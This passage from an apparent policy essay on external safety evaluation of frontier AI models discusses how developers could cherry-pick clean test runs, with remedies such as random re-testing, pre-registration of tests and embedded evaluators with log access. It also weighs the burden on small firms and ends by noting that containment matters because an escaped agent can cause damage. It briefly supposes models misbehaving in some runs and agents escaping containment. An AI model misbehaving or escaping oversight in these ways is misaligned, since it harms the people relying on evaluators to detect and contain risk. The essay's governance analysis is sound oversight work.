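If developers must share internal results before a targeted test, some will be tempted to share only the good ones. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs. A set of 20 runs has a 36% chance of showing no misbehaviour (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A developer that runs five such sets has an 89% chance of getting at least one clean set (1 − 0.64⁵ ≈ 0.89), and could report that set truthfully while leaving out the others.

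Charnock and colleagues suggest that lasting access to the same model would make such cherry-picking harder, because outsiders could repeat the tests. Repeating every test would use up the time the gate should save, so evaluators could repeat a few chosen at random.

Another remedy, used in drug research, is to register trials publicly. A developer could similarly record each planned safety test before running it, then give the evaluators the full list along with the results. The evaluators would see which tests had no result and could ask why.

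Registration works only if someone follows it up. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised. An AI test is also easier to hide than a drug trial, because a trial involves hospitals, doctors and patients, while a developer can run a test overnight on its own computers. An embedded evaluator with access to those computers' logs could look for unregistered tests, but an outside evaluator would have to trust the developer.

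### The burden on small developers

Preparation takes up a larger share of a small company's time. If two people need a week (80 hours in total) to write the fault list, collect the results and run the trial, that is 10% of the weekly working time of a company with 20 employees, but only 0.1% for one with 2,000. Large developers can probably afford to do much more. The physician's essay puts quality and safety work at 50–90% of the cost of developing a drug, but only a few per cent of the cost of a frontier model. These figures are rough, and the AI estimate comes partly from unnamed industry insiders.

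*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that rules with a fixed threshold will eventually apply to smaller companies that may be unable to comply. Entry criteria can avoid this if they apply only when scarce experts are about to spend time on a serious risk. A small company whose model is well behind the frontier would rarely need to meet them.

When it does, evaluators could do more of the preparation, such as supplying a standard form for the fault list and running the trial themselves. A company willing to share its weights could let a well-equipped evaluator run the model in its own contained environment. Agreeing on common terms in advance would also help, since a small firm may have no lawyer who has negotiated this kind of access before. Containment is the one condition that should not depend on company size, because an escaped agent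 can do the same damage however small its developer is.
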